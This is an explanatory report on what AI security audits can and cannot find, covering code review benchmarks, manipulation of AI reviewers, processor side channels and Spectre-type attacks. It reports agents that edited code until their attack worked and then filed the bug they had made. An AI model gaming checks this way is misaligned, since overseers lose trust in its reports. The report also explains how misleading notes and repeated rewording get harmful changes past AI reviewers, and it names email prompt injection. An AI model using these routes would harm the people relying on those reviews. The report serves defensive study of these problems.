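# Limits of AI security auditing: hardware side channels, network exploits and social engineering

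## What an AI security audit examines, and what it needs to find a weakness

An AI security audit is a search for security weaknesses carried out mostly by an AI model, which either reads material or runs tests with tools. Companies have long paid human specialists to do this by reading code and by using automated programs such as fuzzers, which feed software millions of random inputs and watch for a crash. Language models now do a good part of this work, and they find serious flaws even in heavily tested software. *Discovering and exploiting vulnerabilities in critical, real-world software with Claude* (Anthropic, 2026) describes five chains of attack that an unreleased model produced against widely used browsers and operating systems. But an attacker can also target the particular processor and network a program runs on, and the particular employees in charge of it. An auditor who has only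 the source code sees none of these directly.

AI agents, which are models that use tools and work through many steps on their own, can now test things that a model that only reads code cannot, so it is often too strong to say that AI "cannot test" processors, networks or staff. Networks are the clearest case. For *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026), the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) had three OpenAI models attack a cyber range, a simulated computer network built for practising or measuring attacks. The range's designers had not planted a way in. *GPT-6.2 Astra 'blew through' the UK's hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs. The institute had switched off the models' safeguards, and no business loses customers when a server on a simulated network crashes, so the result shows what the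 model is able to do but not what anyone would let it do to a working business.

### How an audit runs

Auditors differ in how much material they get to work with. *AI Red Teaming Methodology*, Ajayi's procedure for the security firm Hacken, distinguishes black-box testing, which uses only the public interface, from white-box testing, where the client hands over source code, prompts, policies and tool settings. Grey-box testing lies between them, with test accounts, logs and some of the code. The code normally comes as a repository, where developers keep a program's files and their history. The auditor also needs a threat model, which sets out who might attack, where they could get in and what they would be after. *Codex Security*, OpenAI's guide to its audit tool, describes a threat model that the tool builds from the repository and that users can edit to reflect how they deploy the application.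 These edits matter because a repository often lacks deployment details.

The auditor next forms a hypothesis about what might be wrong. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) describes a simple setup used at Anthropic. Researchers put a program and its source code into a container, an isolated software environment with no internet connection, and give the model a one-paragraph prompt asking it to find a vulnerability. The model first rates each file from 1 to 5 by how likely it is to contain an interesting bug. Separate copies of the model then take one file each, starting with the most promising. Each copy reads the code, guesses at a flaw, and runs the program to test the guess.

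Most guesses need several rounds of testing. Cloudflare's *Project Glasswing* (2026), an account of similar work at an internet infrastructure company, describes how the model writes code that should trigger the suspected bug, compiles and runs it, and, if nothing happens, uses the failure to revise its guess. Cloudflare's engineers also got better answers when they asked separately whether the code was buggy and whether an outside attacker could reach the bug.

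The run ends with either a statement that the model found nothing or a report. In Anthropic's setup, the report contains steps for reproducing the flaw and a proof of concept, which is a small working attack that demonstrates it. According to OpenAI's developer documentation, its tool provides much the same, along with a severity ranking and, where possible, a proposed fix.

A working demonstration does not always prove that a weakness is real. Cloudflare's *Build your own vulnerability harness* (2026) describes agents that edited the source code until their attack worked, then reported the bug they had created. The company now runs every demonstration against the original code and hands each finding to a second agent, which tries to disprove it and cannot file findings of its own. Of 20,799 raw candidates, 12,057 survived this stage.

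Human reviewers check the findings last, and they are the bottleneck. Help Net Security's *Most of the bugs Claude Mythos found have never been checked* reports that, as of May 2026, the model had produced 23,019 candidate flaws in 281 open-source projects. Outside firms had reviewed 1,900 of them and confirmed 1,726, about 91 per cent. That rate may not hold for the other 21,119, because Carlini and colleagues send the most severe findings to reviewers first. At Cloudflare, a person also has to review any fix an agent drafts before it goes into the product.

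### Reading code, running it, and acting on a live system

In a code-only review, the model reads source code or configuration files and does not touch the running system. An agent that can execute programs gets a private copy of the software to run, crash and take apart. Live testing acts on the actual running system, its network, its hardware or its staff.

Running a program can reveal what an auditor misses when reading its code, as a flaw in the operating system FreeBSD shows. The flaw, 17 years old when Mythos Preview found it, let a network message write past the end of a reserved stretch of memory. From the source code alone, Carlini and colleagues might have dismissed it as harmless, because compilers commonly place a guard value, known as a stack canary, beside such a stretch, and the program halts if anything overwrites the guard. But FreeBSD's build setting adds the guard only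 to functions that contain arrays of characters, and this array held integers. The attempt to build an attack revealed that the guard was missing. A very careful reader could have worked this out from the code and the build settings, but CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, points out that some protections constrain an attack only at run time and do not appear in the vulnerable code. Cloudflare saw its biggest jump in quality when it gave its agents a sandbox in which to crash programs.

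Testing a live system instead of a private copy adds the risk of harm. In *Comparing AI Agents to Cybersecurity Professionals in Real-World Penetration Testing*, Lin, Jones and colleagues (2025) had ten professionals and several AI agents test a real university network of about 8,000 machines. Their own agent found nine valid vulnerabilities. They warn that a large scan can slow or stop services that people depend on, a hostile database command can destroy data, and a successful attack can expose confidential records. While the agents worked, one researcher watched every step and could end the session, and a member of the university's IT staff monitored the network.

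Human testers work under similar restraints. A red team is a group of people, sometimes using AI tools, whom an organisation authorises to attack it to find its weaknesses. The rules of engagement are a written agreement on what the team may attack, how and when, and when it must stop. Ajayi's version also covers spending limits, emergency contacts, handling evidence and cleaning up afterwards.

### Four conditions for finding a weakness

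An audit of any kind can find a given weakness only if four conditions are met. The weakness must show in something the auditor can access. The auditor must be able to run the experiment that reveals it. The failure must be detectable by a test oracle, which is whatever shows a tester that a result is wrong, such as a crash, a broken rule or a stolen file. Finally, the auditor must have permission to run the test. This report uses these conditions to organise the discussion, and no standards body has endorsed them.

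An AI audit falls short when the fact it needs lies outside the material it was given. For example, a bug may be urgent or trivial depending on whether internet traffic ever reaches the affected code in production. The code seldom shows this, so an auditor with only the repository would have to guess. Cloudflare gives the question to a separate agent, which searches configuration records, internal documents and support tickets before it scores the bug.

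The experiment can fail for ordinary reasons. Cloudflare lets its agents file a request when they lack a tool, a machine or a copy of the production settings, and across 128 repositories they filed 25,472 requests. One agent needed a virtual machine (a simulated computer) running the FreeBSD operating system to confirm an attack from end to end. Its hypothesis may well have been right, but the agent could not confirm it until somebody supplied the machine. Money and staff time can fill such gaps, though a laboratory instrument attached to a chip is a much larger request of the same kind.

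Some bugs have a ready-made oracle. Carlini and colleagues concentrated on memory errors partly because a tool called Address Sanitizer detects forbidden memory accesses as they happen, which separates real bugs from imagined ones. Logic bugs, which Anthropic's *Finding logic bugs without general-purpose bug oracles* (2026) defines as conflicts with the implicit rules that govern how software should work, have no such automatic check. In an experiment described in *Anthropic's AI bug tests uncover previously undisclosed flaws* (Pogorelec, 2026), researchers gave Claude Mythos 5 old versions of programs that contained 21 known logic bugs. The model found 11 by reviewing the code alone, and 20 when the researchers also stated the rule that each program was supposed to obey. Some of the gain probably comes from a narrower search, since a stated rule hints at where to look, but the gain is large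 for so little extra information.

An agent can sometimes build its own oracle. *Agentic Property-Based Testing* (Maaz, DeVoe and colleagues, 2025) presents an agent that infers rules from a program's code and documentation, then tests whether the program follows them. This works as far as the code and documentation reflect what the owner wanted. Where they leave a rule out, somebody has to ask the owner, so Ajayi lists the expected security rules among the things a client should hand over at the start.

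A tester with the skill and equipment to find a weakness may still lack permission to test for it. In the study by Lin and colleagues, the university's policy forbade excessively disruptive or destructive actions, so neither people nor agents could test for a weakness that shows only when a busy server collapses. Ajayi requires explicit written authorisation for tests on production systems, real users, physical premises and third-party services. Ajayi also requires it for social engineering, which means getting into a system by deceiving or pressuring a person who has access.

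An audit that meets all four conditions can still miss a weakness. In Cloudflare's early version, a single run caught only about half of the bugs that several runs caught together. The company doesn't claim a miss rate for its current system because nobody has a complete list of the bugs in a real codebase. The remaining misses come from limits in the models' ability, which is improving quickly. Pogorelec reports that without the rules, Claude Sonnet 4.5 found one of the same 21 logic bugs, Claude Opus 4.5 found five and Claude Mythos 5.2 found 15.

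### An office agent as a running example

Suppose a company runs an AI agent for office work on a rented machine in a cloud provider's data centre. The agent reads staff email, buys supplies, and holds login tokens, which are strings of characters that open the company's accounts without a password. An employee must approve any purchase above $1,000. The repository contains the agent's program, the written instructions for its model, and a settings file for the cloud machine.

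This system can have several kinds of weakness. A side channel is an unintended signal, such as timing or power use, that reveals secret data even when the program works as written. Many side channels arise in the microarchitecture, the internal design of a processor, which includes its caches, predictors and buffers. Programs cannot read these parts directly, but they can measure how long operations that use them take. One source of side channels is speculative execution, in which a processor predicts which instructions it will need, runs them early, and discards the results if the prediction was wrong. Prompt injection is text placed where an AI agent will read it and written so that the agent treats it as an instruction.

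| Class of weakness | In the office agent | What a code-only review of the repository would see |
|---|---|---|
| Program logic | Ten orders of $900 to one seller go through without approval, because the program checks each order by itself | The whole check, but not whether the company meant the limit to cover the total |
| Processor side channel | Another customer's program on the same processor times its own memory accesses and works out a login token | Correct code for handling tokens, but not the processor or who shares it |
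| Fault in memory | Another customer's program accesses memory so intensively that a neighbouring bit flips and changes one of the agent's stored permissions | A correct permission check and nothing about the memory chips |
| Network | An administrator opened a port to the internet in the provider's control panel and forgot to close it | A settings file in which the port is closed |
| Person | A caller posing as a supplier talks the employee into approving a false invoice | The approval step, but not the call or the employee's habits |
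| Prompt injection | An incoming email contains text telling the agent to forward its login tokens | That email text goes into the model's input, but not how often the model obeys it |

Some gaps in the right-hand column are harder to close than others. A single scan from outside would find the open port, and an agent with permission could run it in minutes. Resolving the split orders requires no access beyond the repository, only an answer from whoever wrote the purchasing policy. For prompt injection, an agent could send hundreds of hostile emails to a test copy of the office agent and count the successes. Ajayi recommends repeated trials because model behaviour varies from run to run, and advises testers to check that the token actually left the system rather than rely on the model's reply. The leaking token is harder to test because a sandbox on another processor may not reproduce the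 leak, and an experiment on the rented machine could affect the provider's other customers, so the company probably cannot authorise it alone. Testing the telephone call means deceiving an employee, so the company has to decide whether it wants to do that.

Formal verification is another way to check the agent's program. It produces a machine-checked proof that a model of a system satisfies a stated property under stated assumptions. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) reports such proofs of security properties for the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries. A proof that the office agent never writes its token to the wrong place would not rule out the timing leak. For that, the proof would also need a leakage contract, which states precisely what the processor may reveal through side channels when it runs a program, and the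 processor would have to conform to it.

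## What AI review of code finds and what it misses

In September 2026 an unreleased Anthropic model read the source code of EDK II and found a serious 18-year-old flaw. EDK II is the open-source code from which most hardware makers build their UEFI firmware, the software that runs first when a computer switches on. Google's firmware security team had independently found the same flaw in May, using a review system that runs on the company's Gemini models, according to The Hacker News' *Google and Anthropic AI Found an 18-Year-Old UEFI Flaw* (2026).

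The flaw is in the part of EDK II that loads an operating system over the network, which is how companies often set up servers in bulk. A machine that starts this way may receive ICMP errors, short messages that report network problems, and EDK II copies each one into a 504-byte field. Faisal (2026), in *Anthropic's AI Found an 18-Year-Old Critical Flaw Hiding in Server Firmware*, describes two mistakes in the copying loop. When a message exceeds 504 bytes, the loop copies the excess instead of the part that fits. After each fragment of the message, the loop also moves its writing position forward by the total copied so far instead of by the length of that fragment. Three fragments of 100 bytes should bring the position to byte 300, but this loop brings it to byte 600. An oversized message therefore overwrites the firmware's data beyond the field.

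An attacker needs no password but has to reach the machine during the seconds or minutes when it boots from the network. The attack can always crash the machine, but to run code on it, the attacker must also know the exact firmware build. In Google's laboratory, the team ran code this way and switched off the firmware's signature checks. The machine then started an unsigned operating system even though Secure Boot, which should prevent this, was still on.

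Maintainers had revised this code four times, security auditors had reviewed it, and fuzzing projects had targeted it. Other researchers had disclosed nine flaws in the same package in January 2024. But the package had lacked a designated maintainer since mid-2023, so the AI models were partly making up for human neglect. Anthropic's model worked from the code alone, without crash reports or testing tools to direct it. It analyzed what would happen if an ICMP error were abnormally large, a case that human reviewers tend to overlook.

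TianoCore, the project responsible for EDK II, merged a fix on 15 October and published its advisory a week later, rating the flaw 9.5 out of 10 for severity. Anthropic's *Finding and fixing an 18-year-old vulnerability in server firmware* (2026) warns that the fix could take months to reach deployed machines. Each vendor has to build, test and ship new firmware for its own models, and operators then have to restart servers that customers expect to stay online. A review of the current EDK II code would find nothing wrong, but the rented server used by the company with the office agent might still have the flaw, so somebody has to check the firmware version on that machine.

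Models can also combine flaws. A browser runs web pages in a sandbox with few rights, so an attacker who finds one flaw usually needs several more to take over the computer. In April 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude Mythos Preview had chained four vulnerabilities to escape both the browser's sandbox and the operating system's. The five chains an unreleased model built against browsers and operating systems followed in October. A reviewer that can chain flaws can recognise when a seemingly minor one matters because an attacker could combine it with others.

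Vulnerabilities are now found much faster than they are fixed. By 2 November 2026, Anthropic had disclosed 5,087 vulnerabilities in 680 open-source projects and knew of patches for 629 (about 12 per cent) of those vulnerabilities.

### A test on 21 old logic bugs

The EDK II flaw is a memory error. Logic bugs, unlike memory errors, have no ready-made oracle. In the December 2026 study, Anthropic tested models on 21 old logic bugs and compared four ways to look for them. The table gives the results for Claude Mythos 5, as Pogorelec reports them.

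| Method | How it works | Found with code alone | Found when told the rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agentic code review | The model reads the source code, forms guesses about flaws and tests them | 11 of 21 | 20 of 21 |
| Informal correctness proof | The model tries to argue that the program is correct, and looks for a bug wherever the argument fails | 8 of 21 | 21 of 21 |
| Symbolic execution | An engine treats inputs as unknowns and works out which values lead to a violation, with help from the model | 0 of 21 | 13 of 21 |
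| Fuzzing | A program tries very many inputs, with checks that the model has written | 0 of 21 | 1 of 21 |

The model found the 13 bugs in the third row while reading the source code, and the symbolic execution engine confirmed only two of them. The count therefore overstates how much symbolic execution contributed.

All 21 bugs were real, and developers had disclosed them between 2016 and 2026 and then fixed them. Nine came from the database SQLite, eight from image-png, a library for PNG images, and four from the compression tools zstd and Brotli. The model received the unpatched code but not the patch.

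To score a rediscovery, the researchers ran the model's inputs through the old and patched versions of the program. If any input made the two versions give different results, the model had triggered the bug. This is a good test because it needs no human judgement, but it assumes that a model whose input worked had understood the bug. A model could submit 1,000 inputs per run and might have hit some bugs by luck. Luck probably explains little, since fuzzing, which depends on trying many inputs, found almost nothing. The researchers also ran each method three times on each bug and counted the bug as found if any run succeeded, so a company that runs a single review should expect to find fewer.

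Claude Opus 5.5 found 13 of these 21 bugs from code alone, close to the 15 that Mythos 5.2 found. But the bugs were public, so the models might have read about them in training. *Linux, к твоему контролёру есть вопросы* (Antipov, 2026) reports that when each model was asked about all 21 bugs without seeing any code, the newer models remembered some of them. This weakens the comparison between generations, because some of the newer models' lead may come from memory, and the scores do not show how much.

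### New finds in macOS, Caliptra, Linux and Rust

Bugs that nobody had reported are better evidence, since a model cannot have memorised them. While working on the old versions of the benchmark programs, the models found 316 bugs beyond the original 21. Developers already knew about or had fixed 189 of these, and Anthropic is reporting the other 127. The researchers also tried the methods on four other targets.

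In macOS, agentic code review found a flaw in a helper program that runs with full administrator rights on behalf of Finder, the file manager. The flaw let any local user change the owner of a system file and then take control of the machine. Apple attributed it to a race condition, a bug that depends on the order in which two operations finish, and has fixed it. Antipov notes that Apple's newer hardware protections for memory do not stop such an attack, because the program never accesses memory it shouldn't.

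Caliptra is an open-source hardware module for chip security. It checks firmware before loading it, but AI review found that an attacker could swap the firmware between the check and the loading. The developers have fixed this flaw. Where a chip's security depends on published source code, a model can review that code like any other program. Most processors do not come with published designs, and some of their leaks show only in measurements.

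The last two targets are programs that check other programs. The Linux kernel, the core of the operating system, lets users load small programs into it through a facility called eBPF, and a verifier first checks that each one is safe. Claude used informal proofs to find more than 100 cases where the verifier's reasoning was unsound. In one, dating from 2020, the verifier applied a rule about pointers to a comparison of only 32 bits, and so accepted a dangerous memory read. A local user could exploit this to gain higher privileges. Kernel developers have received all the reports and have been releasing fixes over recent months.

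The compiler for the programming language Rust is meant to provide a similar guarantee. It should reject any program that could touch invalid memory, unless the programmer has explicitly marked the code as unsafe. *Claude Found a Seven-Year Bug in the Rust Compiler* (Faisal, 2026) describes a five-line program that breaks this guarantee. The program takes a reference to an element of an array, but destroys that part of the array while still computing which element to use. The reference then points at freed memory. The compiler had accepted such programs since April 2019. Claude found several dozen violations of this general kind, some of which Rust's developers had already fixed. The maintainers list about 178 similar issues as still open. Anthropic calls these bugs rather than security vulnerabilities in the traditional sense, because a programmer would have to write the odd code first.

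Bugs in checkers matter to auditors because auditors rely on the checkers' results. If the office agent were written in safe Rust, a reviewer would skip the search for memory errors, and that would nearly always be the right decision.

### How much of the gap was missing intent

Stating the rule cut Mythos 5's misses from ten to one in code review and from 13 to none in informal proofs. So in most of these cases, the model could follow the code well enough to find the violation but had not worked out which rule to check. Part of the gain may have come from a narrower search, but a program's owner can still remove most of the difficulty by stating the rule in a sentence or two.

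Newer models need this help less. Mythos 5.2 found four more bugs than Mythos 5 from the code alone, which would close 40 per cent of the gap if none of the gain came from memory. Function names, comments, tests and calls from other code all hint at what a program is meant to do. A stronger model can infer more rules from the same hints, so part of the gap came from the weaker model's limited ability rather than from missing information.

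A model can't always infer the rules that code should follow, and the 21 bugs probably understate this limit. SQLite has extensive public documentation, and PNG, zstd and Brotli have published specifications, so a model may have learnt their rules in training even when the researchers did not supply them. An earlier experiment involved a rule that was harder to guess. In *Finding bugs across the Python ecosystem with Claude and property-based testing*, Maaz, DeVoe and colleagues ran their rule-inferring agent on popular Python packages. The agent reported that a function for calculating the date of Easter sometimes returned a day other than Sunday. Its test had run correctly and its rule was sensible, but the maintainers replied that the function was working as intended, because one of its options uses the older Julian calendar.

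The office agent's spending limit is even more specific to the company, since two companies with identical code could reasonably want split orders treated differently. A better model may notice this ambiguity more often, but it cannot determine which treatment a company wants by reading the code more carefully.

The benchmark also leaves out weaknesses that do not affect a program's output, such as side channels. Each of its 21 bugs changes the output for some input, because that is how the researchers scored them. A side channel can reveal a login token while every output stays correct, so even a perfect score would not show whether AI review can find one.

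### How notes and framing sway a reviewer

Other information that comes with the code can mislead a model. Many companies combine models with static analysis, in which a program examines code without running it and writes notes on what it finds. Liu and Gao (2026), in *Trusting the Tool*, tested what a model does when those notes are false. They used pairs of real functions in the languages C and C++, one vulnerable and the other with the flaw fixed. Models audited the same functions under six conditions:

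- no notes
- all the true notes
- true notes about the operations that the fix affects
- true notes about other operations
- a false assurance that the missing safety check is present
- a false alarm that the check added by the fix is missing

The study covered 916 pairs, 11 model configurations from four vendors, and 16,572 audits. True notes raised accuracy by only two percentage points, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from a loss of three points to a gain of seven. False assurances lowered the detection of vulnerable functions by 11 points for deepseek-chat and by 13 to 19 points for four of seven other models. False alarms never significantly lowered accuracy and often raised it.

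The difference seems to arise because an alarm about a missing check leads the model to search the function and find the check, while an assurance that the check exists gives it no reason to search. Liu and Gao found that models disputed assurances far less often than alarms. In a preliminary test with 30 pairs, deepseek-chat judged 10 pairs correctly without notes and 11 with them. When the researchers turned the notes into a checklist, the number fell to five or six, because the model called more functions safe after working through it. Its statements about individual lines of code were nearly always right. Its errors came from leaving things out and from abandoning its own correct judgements in favour of a note.

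Telling the model to be careful did not reliably help. The best instruction, which presented each assurance as a claim to verify, gained 18 points at first but failed on new data. It worked better to check each note against the code in a separate call to the model, then show the auditing model which notes were wrong. On 300 unseen pairs, this raised accuracy under false assurances by 12 points. For a second model, the gain was half as large and not statistically significant. All of these models were given only single functions. An agent with the whole repository and a sandbox might be harder to fool because it could test an assurance by running the code, but only if it ran the test.

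The wording of a request can have a similar effect. In *When AI Agrees Too Much*, Alexopoulos, Alexopoulos and colleagues (2026) tested six models on 247 vulnerable files and 250 fixed ones. They gave each model every file with a neutral request, with a weak or strong suggestion that the code had a bug, and with a weak or strong suggestion that it had none.

| Model | Vulnerable files flagged, neutral request | Vulnerable files flagged, strong claim of no bug | Fixed files cleared, neutral request |
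|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 97.2% | 3.6% | 3.2% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 96.8% | 53.8% | 4.8% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 68.4% | 8.5% | 31.6% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 95.5% | 79.4% | 7.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 97.4% | 75.5% | 4.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 95.7% | 88.8% | 12.0% |

The last column shows that the high scores under a neutral request mean little, because most of these models flagged nearly everything, including files whose known flaw a developer had already fixed (though some of those files may have had other flaws). The researchers read the models' reasons and found that even Claude Opus 4.5 pointed to the wrong problem in 46 per cent of its correct verdicts, so it identified the actual flaw in at most about half of the vulnerable files. The reassuring request removed useful findings as well as worthless ones. Once GPT-4o-mini had been told that the code was safe, it gave the right reason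 for only eight of the 247 flaws.

Opus 4.5 was the least affected model and the only one whose drop was not statistically significant, and current models may be more resistant still. Liu and Gao cite a benchmark of 100 samples in which misleading comments had no significant effect on leading models. A person who keeps rewriting the description of a harmful change is harder to resist than a fixed sentence, and Alexopoulos and colleagues found that such a person can usually get the change past an automated reviewer. Hiding the description restored detection in every affected case, but the reviewer then loses the developers' explanation of their intent. A company could run two reviews, one with the description and one without, and have a person look at any case where the reviews disagree.

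### Blind spots that reviewers share

A second reviewer helps most when it makes different mistakes from the first. If two reviewers each miss 20 per cent of the flaws in a program, together they miss 4 per cent if their misses are independent, but still 20 per cent if they miss the same flaws. The same problem arises when one model writes a program and a related model reviews it. If both have wrongly learnt that a certain library function is safe, the first will misuse it and the second will approve the code.

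The experiments on notes and framing give some indirect evidence that models share weaknesses. Across the models from four vendors that Liu and Gao tested, false assurances shifted verdicts more than false alarms did. All six models that Alexopoulos and colleagues tested flagged fewer vulnerable files after a strong claim that the code was safe. Buying the second review from another company would probably not remove these two weaknesses. But neither study had a model review code that it or a related model had written, so neither measured how many flaws such a review misses.

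Two companies' models found the same flaw in EDK II within about four months. This could mean that the models search in similar ways and would overlook similar things, or only that the flaw was easy to see for anyone who examined that loop closely. Anthropic concludes that other people with similar tools could also have found it.

Models can catch some of their own mistakes. In the Python experiment, an agent wrote a test that passed, then noticed that it had wrapped the whole test in code that suppressed errors. When it removed the wrapper, the test failed and exposed a real bug. The agent could run the program and see the result. Research that Liu and Gao survey suggests that this matters, because models that reconsider their reasoning without outside feedback generally fail to correct it and sometimes make it worse.

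Netskope's *When Mythos Owns The Loop* (2026) describes a stronger version of the same idea. The security company had Claude Mythos Preview prove each bug against a real system, then had a second copy of the model repeat the proof on clean machines. The second copy presumably has all the same blind spots as the first, but whether a bug reappears on a clean machine doesn't depend on either copy's opinion. This check protects against false findings but doesn't catch flaws that neither copy thought to look for, which call for a different method or a person with different experience.

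### False and inflated findings

A reviewer that reports too much can also make a company less safe, because people have to spend time reading the reports. In the first phase of the Python experiment, Maaz and colleagues ran Claude Opus 4.1 on more than 100 packages and collected 984 bug reports. They checked 50 by hand and found that 56 per cent described valid bugs, but only 32 per cent described bugs that were both valid and worth reporting.

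Sorting the reports helped a lot. The model scored every report on a 15-point scale for how likely it was to be valid and worth fixing. Among the top-scoring reports, 86 per cent were valid and 81 per cent were worth reporting. But with such sorting, a person may never see a real bug that received a low score. Newer models also seem to produce fewer false reports, based on Mythos Preview's 91 per cent confirmation rate, though that rate comes from a selected group of security flaws in other software.

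Inflated reports are harder to sort out than false ones because the bug is real and only the danger is exaggerated. Suppose a model reports that anyone who can edit the office agent's settings file can switch off purchase approval. The report may be true, but a person who can edit that file probably controls the machine already and gains little from the bug. If the agent also accepted settings by email, the same report would be urgent. A useful report therefore states what the attacker must have at the start. The accounts of the EDK II flaw do this well. They specify that the attacker must be on the local network, act while the machine is starting, and know the firmware build to do more than crash the machine. Google's review system tests whether an attacker can reach a flaw before an engineer sees the report.

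Suggested fixes need checking as well. The Python agent correctly found that a NumPy function sometimes returned negative numbers where only positive ones are possible, but its proposed fix was wrong. The researchers traced the error to an unstable calculation and wrote a different fix, which NumPy's maintainers accepted.

Much of the work created by bad bug reports falls on open-source maintainers. The Decoder's *Anthropic warns Claude Mythos Preview finds bugs faster than developers can patch* describes them as already overwhelmed by low-quality, AI-generated reports. In response, Maaz and colleagues paid three experts, who spent an average of an hour on each serious bug, and dropped any bug that even one expert doubted. The researchers then checked the remaining bugs themselves before filing any reports.

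A reproducible demonstration makes this work faster, since a maintainer can run it instead of following a long argument. But the maintainer must still judge what the program should do, as the Easter function showed. For the Rust bug, a standard checking tool confirmed that the five-line program read freed memory. Nicholas Carlini, the Anthropic researcher who ran the search and who is not a Rust expert, still had experienced Rust developers verify the example before he filed it. He is holding back more candidates until someone can check those too.

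## Leaks through processor timing

The time a program's instructions take can depend on a secret, such as a login token. The program's output stays correct, so a tester can confirm such a leak only by measuring a running processor.

### How a shared cache reveals a secret

Many timing leaks pass through the cache, a small, fast store that keeps copies of recently used data close to the processor's core. Suppose that reading an item takes 5 nanoseconds from the cache and 80 nanoseconds from main memory. Suppose also that the office agent processes its secret token two bits at a time and looks up each pair in a table with four rows, numbered 0 to 3. The row it reads then depends on the token.

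The attacker is another customer, whose program runs on the same processor and shares the cache. Suppose for simplicity that the cache has four slots and each row can go in only one of them. The attacker's program reads four items of its own, which fill the slots. The office agent then looks up row 2, and the processor makes room for that row by removing the attacker's item from slot 2. The attacker's program now reads its four items again and times each read.

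| Slot | Attacker's read time if the agent did nothing | Attacker's read time after the agent used row 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 ns | 5 ns |
| 1 | 5 ns | 5 ns |
| 2 | 5 ns | 80 ns |
| 3 | 5 ns | 5 ns |

The slow read shows that the agent used row 2, so this piece of the token is 10 in binary. The attacker's program read only its own memory and broke no access rule. Real caches are larger and noisier, and other programs also push items out, so an attacker repeats the measurement many times and analyzes the results statistically. *uGen* (Roy Dipta, Tiemann and colleagues, 2026) traces this method, called Prime+Probe, back to 2006 and cites work that used it to break cryptographic software.

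The usual precaution is constant-time programming, in which no secret affects which address the program reads, which way it branches, or how long an instruction takes. The running time may still vary, but not with the secret. In the example, the office agent would read all four rows every time and use arithmetic to keep the one it needs, so the cache would look the same whatever the token was. This takes four reads instead of one, and developers mostly reserve the technique for cryptographic code.

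A reviewer can check source code against these rules, but the processor runs the machine code that a compiler makes from it. Compilers preserve what a program computes but don't necessarily preserve its timing. A compiler may detect that only one of the four rows affects the result and replace the careful arithmetic with a branch that reads only that row, which makes the program faster but brings back the leak. A different compiler version or optimisation setting may not make this change to the same source code, so the reviewer needs the compiled program. An agent with a sandbox can build and inspect that program if it has the same compiler and settings as the company.

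Even the compiled program isn't enough to determine whether code leaks secrets through timing, because the same instruction can behave differently on two processors. Some processors multiply small numbers faster than large ones, while others always take the same time. Code that multiplies by a secret number can therefore leak information about that number on some processors but not others.

### Spectre

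Constant-time programming protects the code that handles a secret, but Spectre, an attack from 2018, can extract the secret through other code that should never access it.

A program might hold a list of ten items. When someone asks for an item, the program checks that the requested position is within the list, reads the item, and uses its value to decide where in memory to read next. An attacker asks for valid positions many times, so the processor's predictor starts predicting that the check will pass. Then the attacker asks for position 5,000, where a secret is stored.

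The length of the list is not in the cache, so the processor would have to wait for it before finishing the check. Instead, it predicts that the position is valid and continues. It reads the secret and uses it to choose the next place to read. When the length arrives and the check fails, the processor discards both results, and the program correctly refuses the request. But the second read has left data in the cache, and the attacker can use timing to find out where that data came from. Schwarzl and Pedersen, in *A revisit of remote Spectre attacks on Cloudflare Workers*, compare this data to the footprints left in mud by a hiker who takes the wrong path and turns back.

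A code reviewer would find nothing wrong with the check's logic, since the program never accepts an invalid position. A good reviewer, human or model, could still recognise the pattern and warn that it might leak. Whether the code does leak depends on how far ahead the processor runs, what its predictor stores, and which protections its firmware and operating system have turned on.

The attack above abuses a prediction about whether a condition holds, while a second form, Spectre v2, abuses predictions about where a jump will land. Programs often compute the destination of a jump as they run, and the processor guesses it from records of earlier jumps. An attacker who plants a false record can make the kernel speculatively run a piece of its own code that leaks data. Chip makers and operating system developers have added defences that clear these records or keep one program's records separate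 from another's.

### Safe on one chip, leaky on the next

Processor makers do not always know which of their chips leak. In July 2025, AMD disclosed a group of flaws that can reveal data through the timing of instructions. According to the Xen Project, which maintains software for running virtual machines, AMD had said that its Zen 5 processors were not vulnerable to two of them. The Hacker News' *Google Cloud Warns Three AMD Turin CPU Flaws Could Leak Data* (2026) reports that AMD has now corrected this and added a third flaw. An auditor who checked a Zen 5 machine against AMD's earlier statement would have wrongly cleared it.

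The fix affects Google Cloud customers because Google Cloud's newer machines use these chips. Google has already blocked attacks between virtual machines, but an attacker with code on the same core might still infer data from other programs inside one virtual machine. Customers have to install an operating system patch and then stop and start the machine, because a reboot does not load the new processor information. Google rates the problem as medium severity, and neither company reports any attacks. Google does not explain how customers can tell whether the update has reached a given machine, so even an agent with full access to it might be unable to determine whether the protection was ready.

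Newer designs can also remove a leak. VMScape, a Spectre attack that crosses the boundary between virtual machines and their host, affects AMD processors from Zen 1 to Zen 5 and several generations of Intel processors. AMD's upcoming Zen 6 is immune because it isolates the predictor's records between contexts, according to 快科技's *AMD Zen 6传来好消息！彻底不受VMScape漏洞影响* (2026). A company could therefore gain or lose this weakness by moving the same office agent from one AMD server to another, without changing any code in its repository.

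The pattern extends beyond the two largest makers. In 2018, the foundation behind RISC-V, an open standard for processor instructions, said that none of the RISC-V chips announced by then was susceptible to Spectre. Researchers have since demonstrated several Spectre attacks on two commercial RISC-V designs, the XuanTie C910 and the SiFive P550. *ProcReverser* (Lyu, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) cites those researchers' advice that engineers test Spectre protections on each processor design, at least until the standard includes a guaranteed way to stop speculation.

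### Two attacks that got past defences in 2026

Interrupt Injection defeats a defence against Spectre v2 by corrupting the predictor's records after the defence has cleaned them. Trujillo and Yan observe in *TONTOU* that there is always a short gap between this cleaning and the protected jump that uses the records. An ordinary program can set a timer, and when it runs out, the processor interrupts its current work to run kernel code called the interrupt handler. If the interrupt falls inside the gap, the handler can put a false record back.

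On AMD's Zen 2 processors, the gap covers only six bytes of machine code. The two researchers still hit it in about 2 per cent of tries under the conditions they needed, and they ran the attack on all eight cores at once. On a machine with the latest protections, they read kernel memory at 5.47 bytes per second with 92 per cent accuracy. They also searched memory for the file that holds the hashed passwords and found it in five of ten attempts, which took 18 minutes on average. The attacker must be able to run code on the machine but needs no special rights.

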